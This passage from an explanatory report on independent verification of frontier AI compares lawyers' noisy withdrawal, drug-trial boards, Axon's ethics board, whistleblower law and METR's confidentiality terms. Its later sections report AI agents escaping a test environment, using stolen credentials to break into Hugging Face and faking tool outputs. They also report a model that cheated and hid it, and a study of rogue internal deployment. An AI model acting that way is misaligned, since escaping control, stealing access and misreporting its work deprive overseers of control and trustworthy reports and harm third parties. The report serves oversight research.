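| When | Within one business day of withdrawing, with disaffirmance promptly afterwards | No deadline | Within two business days of the lawyer's written notice to the company |
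| Content | The lawyer has left for "professional considerations" and disaffirms particular statements | Confidential facts, as far as necessary | The lawyer's notice and the circumstances around it, with no disaffirmance |

Under the alternative, an outside lawyer would still have had to withdraw, and an in-house lawyer would have had to stop work on anything connected with the violation. Violations that had already ended would no longer have led to a withdrawal notice.

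The alternative would have warned investors directly. One commenter had complained that the original proposal did little to inform them, since the lawyer's notice went only to the SEC. But the SEC conceded that a company accused of wrongdoing may be less likely than its lawyer to report the matter, and that a disaffirmance would have made the meaning of the withdrawal clearer. The SEC also asked whether a company should be able to keep the notice private if its independent directors decided, on legal advice, that the lawyer had acted unreasonably.

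### Whether clients would stop confiding in their lawyers

The SEC received more letters against noisy withdrawal than for it. According to *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (Kirby and Marino, 2003), the debate was largely between law professors, who supported it, and practicing lawyers, who opposed it. Kirby and Marino were themselves practicing lawyers who opposed it, and their firm had signed one of the opposing letters.

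Practicing lawyers worried most about losing their clients' trust. If executives knew that a lawyer might have to alert the SEC, they could keep the lawyer out of meetings where awkward facts might come up. The lawyer would then have no chance to talk them out of breaking the law. A committee of the California state bar thought that companies might avoid asking for advice on close or controversial questions, where they need it most. Simon, a law professor who sided with the opponents on this point, wrote that requiring lawyers to report outside the company might chill communication far more than requiring them to report up within it.

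Koniak and colleagues replied that this had already been tested. Most states let lawyers reveal confidential information to prevent or repair a client's fraud, and four states required it. The professors pointed out that nobody claimed lawyers and clients in those states had stopped talking.

This reply is good but not conclusive. Clients may have continued to confide in their lawyers because they didn't expect the lawyers to use the permission. Krach quotes a 1983 newspaper report that called it "almost unheard of" for a lawyer to blow the whistle on a client. The four states with a duty are a better comparison, but one of the senators behind Section 307 complained that state ethics rules often went unenforced. A federal duty backed by the SEC's power to bar lawyers from practicing before it might have frightened clients much more.

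The OPM case offers only limited support to either side. Goodman wanted a promise of complete confidentiality before he would say more, as the rule's opponents would predict. But he still told Singer Hutner part of the story when the firm refused, and the accountant supplied the most important facts. In a large company, the evidence may reach the lawyers through someone who isn't involved in the fraud.

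### How much "professional considerations" gives away

Opponents also argued that the notice would reveal confidences, whatever its wording. The New York State Bar Association's business lawyers warned that the proposed rules could lead to "wholesale revelations" of protected communications. The SEC answered that the lawyer would signal that something was wrong without revealing any privileged communication. But it also expected a noisy withdrawal to virtually guarantee an immediate inquiry, which suggests that it knew how much it would learn from the notice.

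The lawyer would have written very little in the notice, but anyone who knew the rule could have inferred a good deal from it. A compulsory notice would have meant that the lawyer had seen evidence of a material violation, had taken it to the company's directors, had found their response inadequate, and believed that the violation was continuing or imminent and would probably do substantial financial harm. The SEC would also have learned from the disaffirmance which filing was affected, but not who had done what or what the evidence was.

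A reader who didn't know the conditions for sending the notice would therefore have learned much less from it. The same would be true of a similar notice from an AI verifier. Under the SEC's proposal, a lawyer could also have used the same phrase for a past violation, when withdrawal was optional, so even an expert might not have known whether the violation was in the past.

A notice that protected confidentiality better would have been less useful. If the SEC had let lawyers use it for more reasons, such as a dispute over fees, each notice would have revealed less, but the SEC would have had less reason to investigate.

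### Mistaken warnings

A lawyer could also be wrong, because the proposal didn't require an investigation and the lawyer might have seen only a small part of the evidence. The SEC recognized that investors might treat a lawyer's departure as proof of wrongdoing before any formal proceedings began, which could make it more expensive for the company to raise money. The ABA objected that the alternative would give lawyers too much power, because they could withdraw to force a company to disclose something.

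How often this happened would depend on how sure the lawyer had to be. Koniak and colleagues suggested that a lawyer should need only "probable cause" to think there might be a violation before reporting up, but that a noisy withdrawal should require evidence making a violation more likely than not. They considered the stricter legal standard of "clear and convincing evidence" too high for cases that threatened substantial injury.

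Under the "more likely than not" standard, almost half of the warnings would have been false if every lawyer who made a noisy withdrawal had been exactly 51 percent sure and had judged the odds correctly. The actual share would probably have been lower, because lawyers would often have had stronger evidence and the company would have had several chances to answer it. The SEC's alternative, which required the lawyer to conclude that there was "substantial evidence", was meant to screen out more weak cases, but the SEC asked whether it would exclude so many cases that the rule no longer protected investors.

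Lawyers' own interests could have led them to give notice too often or too rarely. The SEC could have disciplined a lawyer for wrongly staying silent, so a nervous lawyer might have given notice to be safe. One commenter feared that lawyers would face lawsuits whether they complied or not, and the SEC asked whether they needed protection from civil claims. But a lawyer who withdraws loses the client, so when a firm depends heavily on one client, the greater danger is that it gives no warning at all. Singer Hutner, for example, stayed all summer with a client that supplied most of its income, despite a direct warning from the accountant.

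### State rules, foreign law and the SEC's authority

Lawyers answer mainly to the ethics rules of the state that licensed them, and opponents feared that the SEC would force some lawyers to break those rules. The Association of the Bar of the City of New York listed this among the chief objections to the proposal. Several foreign lawyers told the SEC that a noisy withdrawal would violate the laws of their countries.

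US lawyers whose clients were committing fraud faced less conflict between SEC and state rules than it might seem. The SEC cited a count of 41 states that permitted or required disclosure to prevent a criminal fraud, which put the ABA's model rule forbidding it in the minority. Koniak and colleagues added that virtually every state already permitted a noisy withdrawal. They wanted the SEC's rule to override any state rule that forbade what the SEC required or allowed.

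But the SEC's rules cover more than fraud. Kirby and Marino pointed out that a "material violation" could be a breach of a director's duty to the company, and that no state let lawyers disclose confidences about violations that didn't amount to fraud. They were criticizing Part 205's permission to disclose confidences, but their criticism also applies to compulsory noisy withdrawal, which the same kind of violation would have triggered. New York also let lawyers decide whether to disown an opinion, while the SEC would have required them to do so.

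The alternative proposal avoided some of these problems by having the company give the notice, so lawyers wouldn't have had to inform on their own clients, but it did little to satisfy opponents. 79 Law Firms (2003), a joint letter that Kirby and Marino quote, argues that the chilling effect would be "equally adverse" whether the lawyer or the company told the SEC.

Some opponents also doubted that the SEC had the authority to require noisy withdrawal. A D.C. Bar Section argued that the requirement went far beyond the plain language of Section 307. Senator Michael Enzi, who had supported the section, told the Senate that it wouldn't require lawyers to report violations to the SEC. Supporters replied that Congress had ordered the SEC to write minimum standards "including" a duty to report up, which left room for others. The SEC also distinguished between reporting a violation and reporting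 only that a lawyer had left. This was a reasonable reading of the Act, but Enzi's remark gave opponents an argument against it.

### The case against quiet exits

Supporters thought that reporting up would often fail if companies faced no consequence for ignoring the lawyer. Koniak and colleagues wrote that if lawyers can only resign quietly, a dishonest company can keep cheating investors until its next lawyer has to resign, and then do the same with another. They could hardly imagine a board choosing a noisy withdrawal over obeying the law.

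The argument for noisy withdrawal assumes that some boards would ignore a quiet warning. The senators who sponsored Section 307 seemed to think directors would act once they knew about a violation, but the SEC gave Lincoln Savings and Loan as a counterexample. A federal judge found that its directors had "completely abdicated their duties" by paying $94 million to its parent company, which had no right to the money. A lawyer who had reported a violation to that board might have achieved nothing.

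For the same reason, supporters were wary of leaving the announcement to the company. Eliot Cohen (2003), an investor in Hong Kong, told the SEC that it was "unfathomable" that a company which refused to clean up wrongdoing would disclose it promptly and accurately. Kirby and Marino report that the law professors were willing to accept the alternative only if lawyers were required to tell the SEC when the company failed to do so. The SEC had proposed only to allow lawyers to do this.

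It isn't clear that the SEC's rule would have stopped OPM in time. Under it, a notice in September 1980 would have brought in investigators six months before the bankruptcy. But the victims were lenders, and the SEC's proposal didn't require anyone to tell them. The new law firm would have depended on a warning from OPM's chief legal officer, who was also new and had been told the same false story. Koniak and colleagues saw this weakness in the proposal and recommended that new lawyers also have a duty to ask about earlier reports of violations.

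An earlier notice would have done more good, since OPM obtained most of its last $70 million or so while Singer Hutner was still its law firm. Under the SEC's proposal, the firm would have had to report the accountant's evidence to OPM's executives, and then to its directors if they did not respond appropriately. It could also have gone straight to the directors, since Goodman was behind the fraud. But one of those directors was a Singer Hutner lawyer, and the trustee believed he had been at least a reluctant participant in the fraud. The threat of a notice to the SEC might have mattered more than the internal report.

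### What became of the proposal

The second round of comments closed on 7 April 2003. Some observers expected the SEC to choose the alternative, but in August Kirby and Marino still described both versions as pending. The SEC never adopted either.

Several things probably counted against adoption. The bar was strongly opposed, the SEC had already done what Congress expressly ordered, and Part 205 already let lawyers report out. Simon had urged the SEC to make noisy withdrawal compulsory only if this permission proved ineffective. Outsiders would find that hard to judge, because a lawyer who decides not to report out doesn't have to tell anyone. The ABA also moved closer to the SEC in August 2003, when it changed its model rules to let lawyers reveal some frauds that clients had used their services to commit.

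Part 205 took effect that summer, and its basic design has not changed. Lawyers must report evidence of a violation within the client company and may report it to the SEC. A firm in Singer Hutner's position would now have to take the accountant's evidence to its client's board if the executives did nothing, but Part 205 would still allow it to resign without telling the SEC.

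## Dissenting in public or reporting to an authority

Like a lawyer under Part 205, a verifier has to decide whether to tell anyone outside, but the law usually gives the verifier less support. Suppose Petrel has found that L-4 is over the threshold, having solved 33 of the 60 tasks, and Larkfield won't correct its claim.

Petrel, as an organization, could publicly contradict Larkfield and continue the engagement. It could reveal only what its contract allows, and it would risk a lawsuit and losing access to Larkfield's next model. Its best protection would be independence from Larkfield, because a developer can't easily punish a verifier that someone else appointed.

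The people who worked on L-4 could instead resign together and publish their reasons. Their numbers would be their main protection, since Larkfield could hardly dismiss all of them as cranks. But their confidentiality agreements would still apply after they left, and they would lose whatever influence they had.

One analyst could instead report the matter to an authority, such as the state attorney general. The law sometimes protects people who do this, even if they hand over trade secrets, but only if it covers that person, that kind of problem and that recipient. The analyst would risk their career in a very small field, and the public might never learn of the report.

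### The board that contradicted AstraZeneca

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79 percent effective in a trial run mostly in the United States. The announcement, *AZD1222 US Phase III trial met primary efficacy endpoint in preventing COVID-19* (2021), based the figure on 141 cases of illness among 32,449 participants.

Large drug trials have an outside panel called a data and safety monitoring board. Its members can see who received the drug and who received the placebo, while the company and its researchers can't. The board for this trial had 11 members, including statisticians, doctors and ethicists. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, had appointed them to oversee the trials of all the major federally supported Covid vaccines.

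The board had been arguing with AstraZeneca in private for weeks, according to *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data* (2021), a Washington Post report carried by The Nation Thailand. When the board first saw the 79 percent efficacy figure, based on data up to 17 February, it called the figure "unstable" because many possible cases still needed checking. It later saw data up to 16 March, which gave 75 percent. Another 33 possible or probable cases were unresolved, and the board warned that they could lower efficacy to 69 percent. It strongly recommended that AstraZeneca review them, but the company then announced the 79 percent figure.

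Late that Monday, the board wrote to AstraZeneca and to government officials that the company had chosen the most favorable data over the most recent and complete. Early on Tuesday, NIAID, the NIH institute responsible for infectious diseases, made the objection public in a statement quoted in Nordic Life Science's *NIAID statement on AZD1222 US Phase III trial data*. The institute reported the board's concern that AstraZeneca might have used outdated information, but gave no figures. It urged the company to work with the board and publish up-to-date results.

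The official statement was therefore much like a noisy withdrawal, although nobody withdrew. Readers learned from it that the result was in dispute and roughly why, but not by how much. They learned of the range from 69 to 75 percent only because the Post had obtained the board's letter.

AstraZeneca published a revised figure on Thursday, three days after the first. Its *AZD1222 US Phase III primary analysis confirms safety and efficacy* (2021) put efficacy at 76 percent, with a confidence interval of 68 to 82 percent, based on 190 cases. Another 14 possible cases still needed checking.

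A rough calculation shows why the board cared about the missing month of data. Efficacy is the percentage by which a vaccine reduces the rate of illness compared with the placebo. Twice as many participants received the vaccine as the placebo, so 79 percent efficacy with 141 cases implies about 42 cases in the vaccine group and 99 in the placebo group. The revised result implies about 62 and 128. The extra 49 cases therefore included about 20 vaccinated people and 29 who had received the placebo, an efficacy of only about 65 percent. That is too few cases to show that the vaccine had become less effective, but leaving them out made it look more effective than the fuller data did.

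AstraZeneca had a reasonable defense. The trial's plan called for an interim analysis once there were at least 75 confirmed cases, and the company said the 79 percent figure came from that analysis. The revised figure was also closer to the company's original number than to the bottom of the board's range. But the board had objected to AstraZeneca publishing an old number when the company knew of a newer, less favorable one, and had never claimed that the vaccine didn't work.

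The objection may have damaged confidence in a good vaccine. Anthony Fauci, who headed the infectious diseases institute, thought the vaccine was probably very good and that the dispute could only "cloud the picture". The virologist Angela Rasmussen blamed AstraZeneca for the dispute but worried that it would make people suspicious of every Covid vaccine. Adrian Hill, one of the Oxford scientists who developed the vaccine, accused the board of "extraordinary behavior". Stephen Evans, a drug safety expert, said boards sometimes disagree with researchers, but usually in private.

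The board succeeded partly because it was disputing a single number, which AstraZeneca could quickly recalculate. AstraZeneca had not chosen the board's members, and the board had powerful allies in the officials it could write to, who were helping to pay for the trial and were free to speak publicly. The participants' data stayed confidential throughout. Petrel also disputes a single number, but Larkfield invited it in, and no agency expects to hear from it.

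### Nine of twelve leave Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. The board could advise Axon but not veto its products. According to the board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, and promised to discuss ethically risky products with the board before launching them.

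The members had also signed a limited nondisclosure agreement. They could discuss a product once Axon had made it public, but had to keep it confidential while Axon was developing it or if Axon dropped it.

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a plan to put Tasers on drones. The board considered the plan for more than a year, and in May 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against even a narrow trial, in which police would have used the drones only where they might otherwise have fired a gun. The members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also proposed safeguards and began writing a public report.

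On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced a much bigger plan, to station Taser drones in schools and other public places and link them to surveillance cameras. The board had never considered this use. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that the board's chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, had "begged" Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, not to announce the plan without consulting the board.

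On Sunday, 5 June, a board member told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were resigning. Later that day Axon said it was pausing the project (Dastin and Dave, 2022, *Axon halts Taser drone work*). The nine explained their decision the next day in Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). They wrote that Axon had rejected their advice before, which they had accepted as part of an advisory role. But this time it had bypassed its commitment to consult them, and they had "lost faith in Axon’s ability to be a responsible partner".

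Eight members had voted against the trial but nine resigned, so at least one person who had been willing to let it go ahead also left. This supports the members' explanation, because it shows they weren't all simply protesting that Axon had overruled them.

Their statement revealed the vote and the outline of the trial. The former members fully explained the vote only in a longer report in January 2023. The majority worried that police would misuse the drones, as some already misused Tasers on children, elderly people and people under restraint. They also thought the drones might lead police to use force more often, and that some police forces would fail to enforce whatever safeguards Axon proposed. The Policing Project also summarises the opposing argument, which the board took seriously, that an officer with a Taser drone might not need to shoot.

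If the 2019 terms still applied, the members could talk about the drones only because Axon had announced them. If Axon had kept developing them in secret, the nine could still have resigned, but they could not have told the public why. An AI verifier that objects to a model before its release could easily face the same restriction.

According to *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (Balsamo, 2022), Smith regretted that the members had left before Axon "had a chance to address their technical questions". The pause was temporary. By April 2023 Axon was again describing robots with "less-lethal" weapons as a long-term opportunity, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. Axon told The Markup that the Taser drone was still at an early stage and not for sale.

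Axon had also replaced the board with a council led by one of its own executives. The council's website had no public reports, and the old board's reports were no longer on Axon's site. The idea of armed drones in schools also persisted. *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) reports that a Florida high school installed drones in October 2026 that remote pilots can use to fire pepper gel at an attacker.

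The members gave up a lot of influence inside Axon to get that pause. Their advice had helped to keep facial recognition off the company's body cameras, and after June 2022 they could press it only from outside. A foundation that owned Axon shares did use what they had revealed, citing the company's failure to consult their board when it asked other shareholders to vote to end the drone project.

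Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the nine, told The Markup that ethics boards are useful but that "law needs to be a backstop".

### What the law covers

Neither group relied on a whistleblower law. An analyst at Petrel who wanted to give L-4's test transcripts to an authority would need the protection of one, because the analyst has promised Larkfield not to disclose them. But most whistleblower laws protect employees from their own employer, and Petrel's staff don't work for Larkfield.

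| | Does it cover Petrel's staff? | Does it cover Petrel itself? | Who can receive the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Yes | No | The SEC |
| 18 USC 1833(b) | Yes, against trade secret claims | No | US government officials, attorneys, or a court under seal |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the developer |
| EU whistleblower directive | Yes | Partly, against retaliation | Internal channels, authorities and sometimes the public |
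| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Unclear | No | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or certain people inside the company |

### Securities law: any individual may go to the SEC

SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, prohibits anyone from impeding an individual who wants to tell the SEC's staff about a possible breach of securities law. The prohibition covers enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report.

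The rule also protects people who aren't employees. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million for asking some of its clients to sign agreements that stopped them from approaching the SEC on their own initiative. The SEC has also enforced the rule against privately owned companies, so Petrel's analyst could use it even if Larkfield were one.

But the analyst would need to connect L-4's score to securities law. If Larkfield had told investors that L-4 was below the threshold to sell them shares, the connection would be fairly clear. If the claim appeared only in a system card, the analyst would have to argue that investors relied on it. Making this connection will probably become easier as more AI developers sell shares to the public, because they will have to describe their risks in SEC filings.

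The rule also gives little protection against retaliation. Another part of the same legislation forbids employers to punish whistleblowers who go to the SEC, but Larkfield isn't the analyst's employer and could stop working with Petrel. Petrel might then fire the analyst. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of a listed company's private contractors from retaliation by the contractor. If Larkfield were listed, that decision might protect the analyst's job, but it wouldn't restore Petrel's access.

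### Trade secrets: immunity for a confidential report

In 2016 Congress added an immunity to federal trade secret law, at 18 USC 1833(b). An individual isn't liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers trade secrets disclosed in a court filing made under seal.

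The immunity in the federal trade secret law is probably the most useful US provision for a verifier's staff, because it covers individuals whoever they work for and isn't limited to securities violations. Companies must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees and with individual contractors and consultants. A company that leaves the notice out can't recover punitive-style damages or legal fees from that person under the same law.

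In L-4's case, the suspected violation could be of SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, which prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The analyst could give the transcripts to the attorney general's office and explain that L-4 had solved 33 tasks. Larkfield could reply that it had described the model in good faith and on reasonable grounds, which is a defense under SB 53. But the analyst needs only a suspicion to make the report.

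The immunity applies to claims under trade secret law, and Congress didn't mention claims for breach of contract. Larkfield could still sue the analyst under the confidentiality agreement, though a court might refuse on public policy grounds to enforce it against an honest report of a crime or other violation. The immunity doesn't cover a report to a journalist, and it doesn't seem to cover one to the UK AI Security Institute, because Congress listed only American officials. It also doesn't protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

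### California: only the developer's own risk staff

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its whistleblower sections bar AI developers from using a contract or policy to stop a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Developers also may not punish the employee for reporting them.

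The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Roughly, a catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

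These sections cover only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer at Larkfield who came across the 33 successes while fixing a server might not qualify, and Petrel's analyst would not, despite having worked on nothing else for weeks.

SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have protected contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on a model's risks. SB 53's narrower wording matters more now that developers are bringing in embedded evaluators, who would probably have to persuade a court that they were legally employees before SB 53 protected them.

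### Europe: contractors and sometimes the public

European law covers verifiers best. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects employees, self-employed people, shareholders, volunteers, and anyone who works under the supervision of a contractor or supplier. Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, took effect on 2 August 2026 and applies the directive to reports of breaches of that Act. The European Commission's AI Office opened a channel for such reports in November 2025.

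A whistleblower who has reasonable grounds to think a disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach isn't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and nobody can sign this protection away in advance. Under the directive, blacklisting someone or cancelling a contract for services counts as retaliation. The directive also protects organizations the whistleblower works for. If Larkfield ended Petrel's contract because an analyst had gone to the AI Office, Petrel itself might have a claim.

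The directive also protects some public statements. A whistleblower may go public if an authority hasn't taken appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They may do so immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that reporting to the authority would lead to retaliation or achieve very little. None of the American provisions described here offers similar protection.

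However, a false safety claim isn't automatically a breach of the AI Act. The analyst would have to connect it to a duty under the Act, such as the requirement that developers of the most capable models assess and reduce systemic risks. The directive also takes effect through the national laws of EU members, and an American verifier with an American contract couldn't assume that a California court would follow those laws.

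### The federal bill

The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and members of both parties introduced in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law or security failures that might let someone steal advanced AI. It would also protect them if they report a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law.

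This would close the largest gap in the existing US rules, because much of what verifiers look for is dangerous but legal. A company also couldn't use a contract to make people waive their rights. The bill may not cover Petrel's analyst, though. A self-employed evaluator would qualify, but Larkfield's contractor is Petrel, and the analyst is Petrel's employee. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

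### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Verifiers also depend on people inside the developer who are willing to talk to them. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, including its Safety and Security Committee, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

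ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) includes conflicting accounts from OpenAI and the researchers. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, and gave no further details.

Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said nobody had explained further. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety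 monitors into the company.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job is to talk to a verifier may still tell it something the company wanted to keep confidential, and a company may enforce a reasonable rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. OpenAI also had good reason to control information about a break-in, since some details could help other attackers.

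Whoever is right, the dismissals are a problem for verifiers. The three researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they had before. Petrel has transcripts for only 20 of L-4's tasks, so it may need a Larkfield engineer to mention that the other 40 show more cheating, or that an earlier run gave a higher score. An engineer who has just seen colleagues lose their jobs may answer only the exact question, or refer Petrel to the lawyers. Petrel won't know what it has missed, so it can't warn readers if it attests to Larkfield's claim.

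The laws described above do little to protect that engineer. METR is not a government official, an attorney or part of the developer, so a conversation with METR isn't a protected report under Rule 21F-17, the trade secret immunity or SB 53. Even the European directive mainly protects reports to internal channels and authorities. A safety employee in California may therefore have clearer legal protection when reporting an employer to the attorney general than when answering questions from a verifier the employer invited.

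Employees don't normally need legal protection for conversations their employer has authorized, but they are at risk if they and the company disagree about what it authorized. A verifier can reduce this risk by getting the developer to confirm in writing, before the work starts, which employees may speak to the verifier and about what. Agreeing that the verifier may confirm what it asked for would also help. METR might have been able to settle part of the dispute by publishing its exchanges with Korbak, but a confidentiality agreement would normally prevent that.

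## What confidentiality agreements in frontier AI testing let a verifier say

METR could not have objected in public when it first tested frontier models. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it did all of its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements and had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and it asked people not to say that it had "audited" either model.

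By 2026 METR could say much more, but the terms still varied by engagement. The table compares four of its engagements to Accenture's work at Anthropic, the main case in which the developer pays.

| Engagement in 2026 | Could the developer block the report? | Could it redact? | Could the verifier reveal cuts? | Could the developer leave unseen? | Who paid the verifier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
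| Frontier Risk Report pilot, four developers (February to March) | Not the joint report | Yes | Yes | Yes, until it approved any of its own material for the report | METR's donors |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI (June) | Yes, where a conclusion about risk relied on non-public information | Yes | METR did describe OpenAI's review | No such right mentioned | METR's donors |
| Break-in by OpenAI's agents (August) | No such right reported | Yes | Yes | No such right reported | METR's donors |
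| Research acceleration at Anthropic (August to October) | Not the main conclusions | Yes | Yes | Difficult after 15 October, when Anthropic announced METR's presence | METR's donors |
| Accenture at Anthropic (announced in September) | Probably | Probably | Unclear | No, because Anthropic had announced it | Anthropic |

In addition to donations, METR receives model access and tokens from AI developers, and it lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners. It uses the access and tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a developer that stopped cooperating could disrupt more of METR's work than a single evaluation.

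### OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5.6 Sol post

For the June evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. In exchange, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before METR published it.

METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company's reviewers would look for confidential information and not judge METR's conclusions, and by METR's account OpenAI kept to it. But OpenAI still had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, so METR could freely publish only the parts of its evaluation that relied on information since made public.

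That right could have covered the most important parts of the post, including METR's conclusion on the "Critical" threshold, which relied partly on OpenAI's own benchmark scores. METR also drew on incidents inside OpenAI in which the model had cheated and concealed its misbehavior. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and disclosed these incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If OpenAI had blocked any mention of the incidents, readers would not have learned about the misbehavior or why METR took some reassurance from how OpenAI handled it.

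An informal understanding works as long as both sides want to keep it. OpenAI had little to gain from breaking this one, since METR's conclusion was favorable. The understanding would have faced a much harder test if METR had concluded that the model was over the threshold.

### Silent exit

OpenAI's terms in June were stricter than the ones it had accepted a few months earlier for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which none of the participating companies had the right to approve. The report covers a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the danger that AI agents inside these companies might start running on their own without anyone's knowledge. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start such a "rogue deployment" on a small scale but couldn't make it hard to shut down.

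Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The company decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

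The companies also had what METR calls a silent exit. Until a company approved some of its own non-public information for the report, it could leave for any reason without the public being told. A company could therefore read METR's private report about itself before deciding whether to stay.

Suppose ten developers join an exercise like this, and the private reports identify serious safety problems at four of them. If three of those four leave, the public report covers seven developers, one of which has serious problems. Readers don't know that ten developers joined, and they see a rate of 14 percent instead of the true 40 percent, even though every sentence in the report is accurate.

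The four companies METR named evidently stayed in the pilot, but readers can't tell from the report whether a fifth joined and then left. Amazon, for example, is on METR's list of past partners in risk assessments but was not among the four. It probably worked with METR on something else, and nothing suggests that it left the pilot. Still, because companies could leave without the public knowing, it is hard to rule this out for any company, which is a little unfair to those that never joined.

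The silent exit may still have been worth offering. Four competing companies had never before given one outsider this kind of access, and some might have refused if they couldn't back out. METR wrote that the pilot gave it more access and more editorial independence than its earlier engagements. It also wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability", and gave the silent exit as one reason.

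### What a redaction statement covers

Like the other companies in the pilot, Anthropic could remove or anonymize non-public information about itself. To address this, METR published a redaction statement, a note on whether a developer has removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR stated that the companies in the pilot had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

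METR calls such a statement "qualified" if it mentions important redactions. Auditors use the word in a similar way, but their rules on when to qualify are much more detailed. In the pilot, METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this was a subjective decision. The companies removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR didn't think these redactions needed a mention. So even when a statement was unqualified, there may have been redactions that METR thought didn't matter much.

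A redaction statement also can't cover evidence that the verifier never received. In the August investigation of OpenAI's agents, for example, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, took no payment and gave OpenAI the right to redact, according to a summary by MINT Research. They stated that OpenAI had cut nothing important to their conclusions.

But the investigators made some of their most important findings only on the third visit, after OpenAI had supplied about 1,200 more transcripts. They then learned that agents had been faking the output of their own software tools, and that one agent had organized much of the work. In the earlier data, OpenAI could match only a quarter of the messages about the attack to the agent that wrote them. In the final set, METR could do this for well over 95 percent of all the messages. If the investigators had stopped after two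 visits, they could have published the same redaction statement in good faith and missed much of what happened.

The scope of an investigation also limits what readers can learn from a clean redaction statement. METR and OpenAI agreed in advance on seven questions. Six followed a framework METR had published the day before, and OpenAI proposed the seventh, on how far the test itself had contributed to the agents' behavior. The scope excluded how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it had happened elsewhere and whether OpenAI's fixes would work, which may be the questions outsiders most want answered.

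### Promises of independence, and the talks behind them

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators more freedom. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

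Both companies were privately asking for significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people whom Reuters did not name. The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and that embedded evaluators might take what they learned to a rival.

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October. One of the sources thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October. Reuters published its account on 13 October. METR set out its approach to risk assessment on 14 October, and Anthropic announced its arrangements with METR on 15 October.

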